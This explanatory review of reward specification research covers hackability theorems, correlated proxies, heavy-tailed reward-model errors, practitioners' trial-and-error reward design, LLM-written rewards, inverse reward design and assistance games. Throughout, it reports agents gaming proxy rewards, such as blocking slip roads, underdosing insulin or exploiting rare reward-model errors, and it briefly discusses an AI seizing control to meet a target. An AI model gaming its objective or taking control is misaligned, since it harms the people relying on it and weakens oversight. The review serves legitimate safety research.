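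Two reward functions are unhackable if a change of policy that raises expected return under one never lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose its actions at random), this holds only when the two functions rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, but leaving something out of the reward generally does not.

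The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start of each run and keep to it. Take one policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. Suppose a third policy earns as much true reward as following the best policy in 60% of runs and the worst in the rest, but as much proxy reward as following the best policy in 70% of runs. An agent that follows the best policy in 65% of runs and the worst in the rest earns more true reward than the third policy but less proxy reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair avoids this only if the two percentages match for every policy, in which case both rewards rank all policies the same way. The proof is harder for agents that choose afresh in each state, but the conclusion is the same.

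The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that rarely act at random, because small changes in the action probabilities still produce enough different policies. The result changes when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never act at random. As long as the policies on the list do not all behave alike, every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

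There may be very few such proxies, though. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four policies that never act at random. They tried to simplify a reward function by giving equal value to policies that it ranked differently, while keeping the rest of the order. In every case, they could make only one pair of policies equal without making all four equal.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. It also ignores how much true reward the agent would lose. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Even so, they conclude that optimising a learned reward without limits is unsafe, and recommend using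 such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking it before deployment. The theorem alone doesn't support that advice, because a proxy can be hackable by this definition and still be useful.

### A less demanding standard

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that a designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a measure that goes with good results under that behaviour. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy. A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy.

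In one example, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people normally do, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But agents trained only on average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while the cars behind them remained stuck.

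The definition leads to a guarantee. If the agent does only things that the base policy sometimes does, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each is in units of its reward's standard deviation under that policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies behave. It is zero if they visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, and very large if the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does.

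Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation. If D is 1.44, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If D is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same gain in the proxy is therefore better evidence that the true reward rose if the agent's behaviour stayed close to the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that rewards the proxy and subtracts a penalty based on D. They compared it with penalising the KL divergence between the two policies' actions, the usual method for language models. KL divergence also measures how much two policies differ, but it grows much more slowly than D when the agent does something the base policy rarely does. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength they tried.

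| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

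The insulin task shows why it is not enough to keep an agent's actions similar to those of a base policy. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent gave slightly less of it. Each dose was close to the base policy's, but over time the patients' blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the agent reaches can detect this.

An agent that has to stay near existing behaviour can't discover a much better policy that looks very different. In the pandemic restrictions row, for example, the best agent improved on the base policy by about 1 point, while an agent trained on the true reward improved by almost 10.

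Designers may also find it hard to match the table's results. They need some measurements of the true reward to estimate r, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. The guarantee also depends on r accurately describing the base policy's behaviour.

Using the base policy as the standard avoids a problem with Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupt rewards, which compared agents with an ideal one. An agent can fall far short of the ideal and still do a lot of good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this criticism of much of the field and proposes two other standards. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is that of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft city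 being replaced by a random arrangement of blocks.

They place an agent's performance on a scale between the orthogonal value and the baseline value, which is what people would have had without the agent. In one small simulated world, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline is about 7.8. An agent that achieves 5 has done harm, and one that achieves 3 has undone more than half of the baseline value. The scale distinguishes a robot that breaks a vase from one that destroys a city. It describes how bad a failure is, but doesn't predict which proxies will cause one.

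### Rare errors with very high scores

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes the wrong kind of error.

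"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL penalty and almost no gain in true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns.

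Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an output whose score is far too high. Suppose the original model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy's do so with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to its average score. If t is 1,000, one output in 100 scores above t, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If t is 1 million, one output in 100,000 does, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The agent can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small by exploiting rarer and more extreme errors.

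If the probability instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the same plan has a KL divergence of about 10 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by seeking rarer errors.

The chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would stop the policy in this example. The divergence is about 100,000 when t is 1,000 and about 100 million when t is 1 million, so the penalty grows as the errors become more extreme. But their guarantee is expressed in standard deviations of the errors, so it would be useless if the errors were so extreme that their standard deviation was infinite.

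*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for simple selection. If a measure equals the goal plus normally distributed errors, selecting high scores does little harm. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score tends to mean a worse result among the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty leads to policies of unlimited true value if neither the errors nor the true values are heavy-tailed, the errors are independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad outputs perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors could then average zero at every level of quality, and the highest scores could still go almost entirely to mediocre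 outputs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without the independence assumption.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used one of the models to score another 16,000 strings generated by a language model. Most of the scores were approximately normally distributed, although one set of random strings gave ambiguous results. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. These reward models therefore didn't seem vulnerable to the trick, though the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

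This result is puzzling because other experiments have found that true quality falls when developers optimise a reward model too hard. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors and true value are not independent. Outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. If so, the shape of the error distribution is only part of the problem, and the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked as well as it has.

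The theorem shows only that these bad policies exist, and ordinary training may not find them. A designer can also rule them out by capping the reward, as researchers often do with Atari games by limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a cap can create a new error. In Kwa and colleagues' example of an agent that trades shares, a few huge gains and losses may decide the result, and a capped reward would give the agent no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a moderate one.

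## How do people write reward functions in practice, and what mistakes do they make?

Designers usually list the things that matter, give each a weight and add them up. They train an agent on the total, watch what it does and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Studies of this procedure show that even experienced researchers often write rewards that favour the wrong behaviour or work well only with one learning algorithm.

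### A weighted sum, adjusted by trial and error

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives stability, speed and avoiding collisions as typical terms in such a sum. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a full example from CARLA, a driving simulator released in 2017. At each step, the agent earns

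Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo,

where Δ means the change since the last step. The letter d stands for metres travelled along the shortest route, v for speed in km/h, and c for collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two are the share of the car that is on the pavement (s) and the share in the wrong lane (o).

The weights determine how much of one quantity offsets another. A metre of progress earns 1 point and total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also ends the run, so the main penalty is the loss of the points the agent would have earned on the rest of the route.

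Knox and colleagues asked research teams that had published papers on autonomous driving how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

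Knox and colleagues think trial and error is appropriate for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when an agent's behaviour shows that the reward measures the result badly, as the Lego researchers found when the arm flipped the brick. Otherwise, the designer is changing the problem to suit one algorithm and one length of training, and nobody knows how the reward will work with other algorithms or training lengths.

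### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten of them in detail. They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, but failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Possible problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and none of the eight examined in detail gave any guarantee that it was safe |
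| Ranking trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | 9 of 9 rewards accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes that agents learn | No catastrophic cases, but one racing agent kept to the middle of the track when a better line was available |
| Missing outcomes, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
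| Counting the same outcome twice | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 publications |

The shaping rewards mostly break Russell and Norvig's rule, because they reward what the designer thinks good driving looks like. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another penalised any steering away from straight ahead.

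The second check compares a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with never leaving the parking space. Almost anyone would choose to stay parked. With the CARLA weights, a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns 500 points for distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, and loses about 2 for leaving its lane. Its total is 501, while the parked car earns 0.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

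The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same expected return. Knox and colleagues work this out for a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 to train a simulated car to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 if it crashes and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The returns are

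- 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8 for crossing safely,
- −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1 for crashing halfway,
- −(100 × 0.01) = −1 for staying still.

If the car crosses safely with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and staying still earn the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. Any car that crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six therefore earns more by driving. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward accepts a crash every 110 metres.

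Under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a crash about every kilometre is acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, which implies that they crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. To require even that standard at the intersection, a designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 180,000 points instead of 10.

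These comparisons are rough, but the gaps are far too large for their imprecision to explain. Crossing an intersection is more dangerous than driving the same distance on an average road, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real safety standards.

A better defence of low crash penalties is that an untrained driving agent crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, designers would have to write down the true value, and the publications Knox and colleagues examined did not list it separately from the reward shaping.

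Choosing what to measure can be difficult even without shaping. The share of the route completed, a natural measure of progress, gives the same score to a taxi that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. To weight the outcomes against each other, they suggest expressing every outcome in money. Governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million when assessing small risks.

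### Experts on a simple task

Booth and colleagues tested 30 people on a much easier problem than driving. All had used or studied reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. They had an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The goal is for the agent to be hungry on as few of the 200 steps as possible.

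Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its performance with the best possible. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. So 16 of the 30 experts wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout.

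The usual cause was judging each state on its own. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This sensible-sounding ranking fails because an agent collects the reward again at every step. If the agent stays by the water and keeps drinking, it is always hungry but earns 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent earns about 10 points by eating before it becomes thirsty, then loses about 9 walking back to the water. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever. 83% of participants weighed states this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

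Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting by training three standard algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of the algorithms. One participant's rejected reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

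The 68% figure probably overstates the support for the hypothesis. "Clearly better" meant a gain of 20,000 steps, which is only 4 steps per run, and people who chose badly would count as having overfitted. A separate experiment gives firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Many of the rewards were ones no expert would write, but a smaller test with 107 of the participants' own rewards and four algorithms gave similar correlations, from −0.08 to 0.25.

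Researchers who compare algorithms on a single reward may therefore be measuring which algorithm the designer used while tuning that reward. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the task and one to help the chosen algorithm learn.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can find some of these mistakes without training an agent on each candidate reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the designer calculates which of each pair has the higher return, and if there are no ties the score is

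(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4, so it ranks above a parked car, although a person would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

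Potential-based shaping does not affect the score if runs continue indefinitely and start from the same state. But the score counts every disagreement equally. In the driving example, the single mistaken pair matters most for safety, and a designer who saw only the 0.67 would not know this.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% when they also saw the scores. The "expert" ranking used to compute those scores came from the task's true measure, so the test shows how useful the score is when the ranking is right. In real use, a person would have to supply the ranking, which also takes time.

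Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a person's judgements and a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. Results varied widely within each group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The score also saved little labour, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

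The choice of trajectories limits what any such comparison can reveal. If nobody had thought to include a boat circling in a lagoon, the CoastRunners score could have agreed perfectly with people's rankings. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. An agent trained for longer may still find behaviour that none of those agents showed.

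### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write the formulas and carry out the trial and error. The best-known system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), built at the chip company Nvidia and three universities. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the program code that defines the environment. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains an agent on each. Eureka then picks the best agent using a success score, F, that people wrote in advance. It sends the winning reward function back to GPT-4, with a summary of how F and each term of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 new versions.

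Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, training as many as 400 agents for each task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Without the summaries, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. However, Ma and colleagues used F both to select Eureka's rewards and to compare them with the experts' rewards, so the comparison shows that the search was good at raising F.

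The designer still has to specify the goal correctly in F. Suppose someone used Eureka for the vacuum cleaner and set F to the number of units of dirt sucked up. An agent trained with a reward for clean squares would clean both squares and score 2, while one trained with a reward for each unit sucked up would dump dirt, suck it up again, and score 240. Eureka would discard the good reward and spend the remaining rounds improving the bad one.

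F is in one way easier to write than a reward, because it does not have to help the agent learn. It can be a plain test of the final result, as Russell and Norvig advise. But it can still leave out something people want, and a search through hundreds of agents is likely to find one that exploits the omission.

Ma and colleagues accept that the fitness function F may not fully match what people intend, and their experiment with a running humanoid robot illustrates this. They replaced the automatic summaries with a person's written comments on how the robot ran. The resulting robot was slightly slower than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, but its gait was steadier, and a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

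Later systems have mainly improved the search. Eureka builds only on the best reward from the previous round, so it may abandon a promising idea that started badly. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every attempt in a branching tree and can return to earlier ones. The model may change a reward's terms or weights, combine it with a more successful reward, or try something completely different. The model also estimates how likely each reward is to produce expert behaviour, because early attempts often have an F near zero. RF-Agent did better than Eureka and similar systems across 17 tasks, but it still searches for the reward whose agent has the highest F.

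Other work tries to make the model's job easier. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that models usually have to infer which part of a reward caused a failure, and gives them direct measurements of what the reward encourages. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a long task into simple subtasks, which keeps each formula short. Splitting the task this way may bring back the risks of rewarding intermediate steps.

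### Weights from imagined outcomes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither F nor trained agents. The method is intended for cases where trial runs would be dangerous or expensive, such as insulin treatment or pandemic policy.

Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and choose a few measurable quantities. For a pandemic, these might include the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess a realistic range for each quantity. The method then makes up outcomes by choosing a random total for each quantity within its range, and a person or a language model picks the better of two outcomes.

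Each answer narrows down the weights. Suppose someone prefers 10 weeks of lockdown with 200 critical cases to 4 weeks with 500. They accept 6 more weeks to avoid 300 cases, so a week of lockdown must count for less than 50 cases. If they also prefer 4 weeks with 320 cases to 10 weeks with 200, a week must count for more than 20 cases. To make each answer as informative as possible, the method looks for pairs whose ranking varies most across the remaining possible weights.

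Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this with asking a language model to write the whole reward at once. They used Muslimani and colleagues' score to measure how closely each reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched a known true reward's ranking. In one insulin task, the reward a model wrote directly from a realistic description of the goal scored 0.27. When a model used the same description to choose between imagined outcomes, the resulting reward scored 0.85. In the same task, a reward written directly from a very detailed description, which another model had based on the true reward's code, scored only 0.21.

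In one traffic task, the method did worse than writing the reward directly with the realistic description, and in one pandemic task it scored only 0.32 even with the detailed description. The answers came from known rewards or a language model, so it is unclear whether people can sensibly compare made-up outcomes, some of which could never occur. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train agents on the finished rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. Their scores therefore measure how well the rewards rank existing behaviour, but an agent trained on those rewards could still find a loophole.

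## Can the objective be learned, or left uncertain, instead of written down?

The methods described so far nearly always give the agent one fixed objective, whether a person wrote it or a program worked out its weights. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook advice to measure what one wants in the environment, now thinks designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that the machine start out uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence. Several methods put parts of this idea into practice, and developers already train language models on rewards learned from people's comparisons. But a learned objective can also be wrong, and a machine can infer what people want from their behaviour only if it has the right assumptions about how they err.

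### Wiener's warning and the King Midas problem

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act faster than people can follow. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines with the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

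The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and regretted it after touching his food and his family. Wiener's article does not mention Midas, though later authors often tell the two stories together.

Wording the objective more carefully may not solve the problem. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those. The robot in the example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem did this when it used up a household's drinking water to wash the floors.

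Giving an AI a more modest objective may not stop it from seeking control of its surroundings. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI that has to make 15 widgets rather than as many as possible. This AI seems to have less reason to take control, but it may still do so to make sure it hits its target.

Listing every variable may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to an agent that cares about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which the agent's objective is still catastrophic. In one example, the possible states are points on a line, and the agent's favourite point is the one people like least. The agent's choices vary when it optimises only a little, but with enough optimisation it almost always ends up at that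 point.

### A machine that is uncertain about its objective

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls giving machines fixed objectives the "standard model" of AI and proposes to replace it. His later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell explains in *If We Succeed* (2022) that this behaviour includes commands, permissions and inaction as well as choices.

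Under the textbook advice, a designer chooses what to write down, and the agent takes the result as the definition of success. Under the new model, the agent treats a written measure as only one more piece of evidence about what the designer wants. A fixed objective becomes a special case, for tasks whose goal people can state completely. Even chess may not be such a task, because a program able to act beyond the board might try to win by blackmailing its opponent, as the textbook's fourth edition points out. Russell also takes preferences to be about complete futures, including the machine's conduct along the way, so the new model can account for people who care how an agent behaves. The textbook acknowledges that almost all of its technical material still assumes a fixed objective.

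A small example shows what uncertainty adds. Suppose a household robot has a plan that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead announces the plan and lets the owner switch it off, only a good plan goes ahead, so the expected value is

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

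The robot does best by leaving its off switch within the owner's reach. According to the textbook, a machine has a positive incentive to do this if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective.

The robot's incentive to ask first depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e points, which is less than acting at once when e is above 0.4. The incentive also disappears as the robot learns, because a robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by asking and loses something if the owner might refuse by mistake. If that certainty is unjustified, the robot has no incentive to ask even when its plan is bad and the owner would have stopped it.

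Uncertainty is useful here only because the robot can get more information. Russell acknowledges that a machine with no way to learn more can act on the average of its possible objectives. In the example, it would go ahead with the plan.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a reward function that someone has already written. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, and she writes a reward that favors dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which she had not considered.

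The robot knows the reward Alice wrote, w̃, and the training world she had in mind, M̃. It considers many possible true rewards. Each is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the world, such as the number of dirt squares the robot crosses. For each w, the robot calculates how likely Alice would have been to write w̃ if w were what she really wanted. The key assumption is that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants in the training world:

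P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average count of each feature when a robot follows the written reward in the training world, so w·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. The number β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

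P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave w before it saw the written reward.

Suppose the training world has two routes to the target, one over six dirt squares and one over four grass squares. Alice's reward subtracts 1 point for each dirt square and 3 for each grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route, which loses 6 points instead of 12. To keep the sums short, let β be 1 and suppose Alice could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass.

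If Alice really minds grass as much as she wrote, the probability that she would choose the reward leading to dirt is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.998.

If she minds grass no more than dirt, the grass route costs her only 4 points, and the probability falls to

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.12.

A robot that began with equal odds would now be about 89% sure that she minds grass.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −100, 0 or +100 points. Neither training route contains lava, so no lava weight Alice could have written would change either route's score. All three values explain her choice equally well, and each keeps its probability of one third. The weight of 0 in Alice's formula is therefore not evidence that she considers lava harmless.

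In the real world, the direct route crosses two dirt squares and one lava square, and a detour crosses eight dirt squares.

| True value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −102 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| +100 | 98 | −8 |
| Average | −2 | −8 |
| Worst case | −102 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward drives into the lava, because −2 is better than −8. So does a robot that has done all the inference above and then maximises the average. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a rule for cautious planning, in which the robot chooses the route with the best worst case,

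max over routes ξ of [ min over plausible w of w·φ(ξ) ],

where φ(ξ) counts the features along the route. This robot takes the detour. It has no such fear of dirt or grass, because the training world showed roughly what they are worth and the plausible rewards mostly agree about them. Its caution is greatest where Alice gave no guidance.

The rule would also make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions. The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each route with. If staying put counts as zero under every possible reward, a very uncertain robot will try not to move. In their tests, comparing routes with typical behaviour in the training world worked best.

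They tested the method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of each test map. Robots using the method ran into lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each square, whose pattern depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava when the reward used those numbers directly, but did worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target.

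Another test imitated a measure that stops matching the goal. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore went to the target that both sensors identified.

The researchers chose the rewards in these experiments themselves or drew them at random, so the results don't test the assumption about designers. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study did not always meet that assumption, even on a small grid.

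Inverse reward design is meant for rewards that worked where the designer tested them and then failed somewhere new. If the reward already fails in the original setting, the method can make things worse. In CoastRunners, the boat circled in the same game for which OpenAI had chosen the score as the reward. An agent using inverse reward design would calculate that the score leads to circling in the training world, and would take this as evidence that OpenAI wanted the boat to circle.

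*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by asking for a separate reward for each training world. Each reward only has to work in its own world, and the robot looks for a single goal that explains them all. If one world contains grass and another contains mud, the designer doesn't have to find weights that suit both. The calculation treats each reward as independent evidence, so it would overcount a mistake that the designer repeats in every world.

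### Learning from what people do

The sum Z(w) is hard to calculate because the robot would have to work out how to behave under every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also use an approximation. The robot treats the behaviour that Alice's reward produces in the training world as if she had demonstrated it, and infers what goal would explain it.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that it maximises, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so the methods need a further rule for choosing among them. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes any behaviour optimal. Later versions allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its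 value.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identify two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt their goals. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee for itself. Second, a person making coffee efficiently is not teaching the robot well. A good teacher would also show it where the spare coffee is, even though this takes longer.

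They therefore describe a game with two players, a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward, but both receive it. Researchers now call this an assistance game. In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot watches the person make two items, and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An efficient worker would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. Making one of each is the best strategy whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). Designers who assume that every demonstration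 is an attempt to do the task as well as possible will therefore misread a person who is trying to teach.
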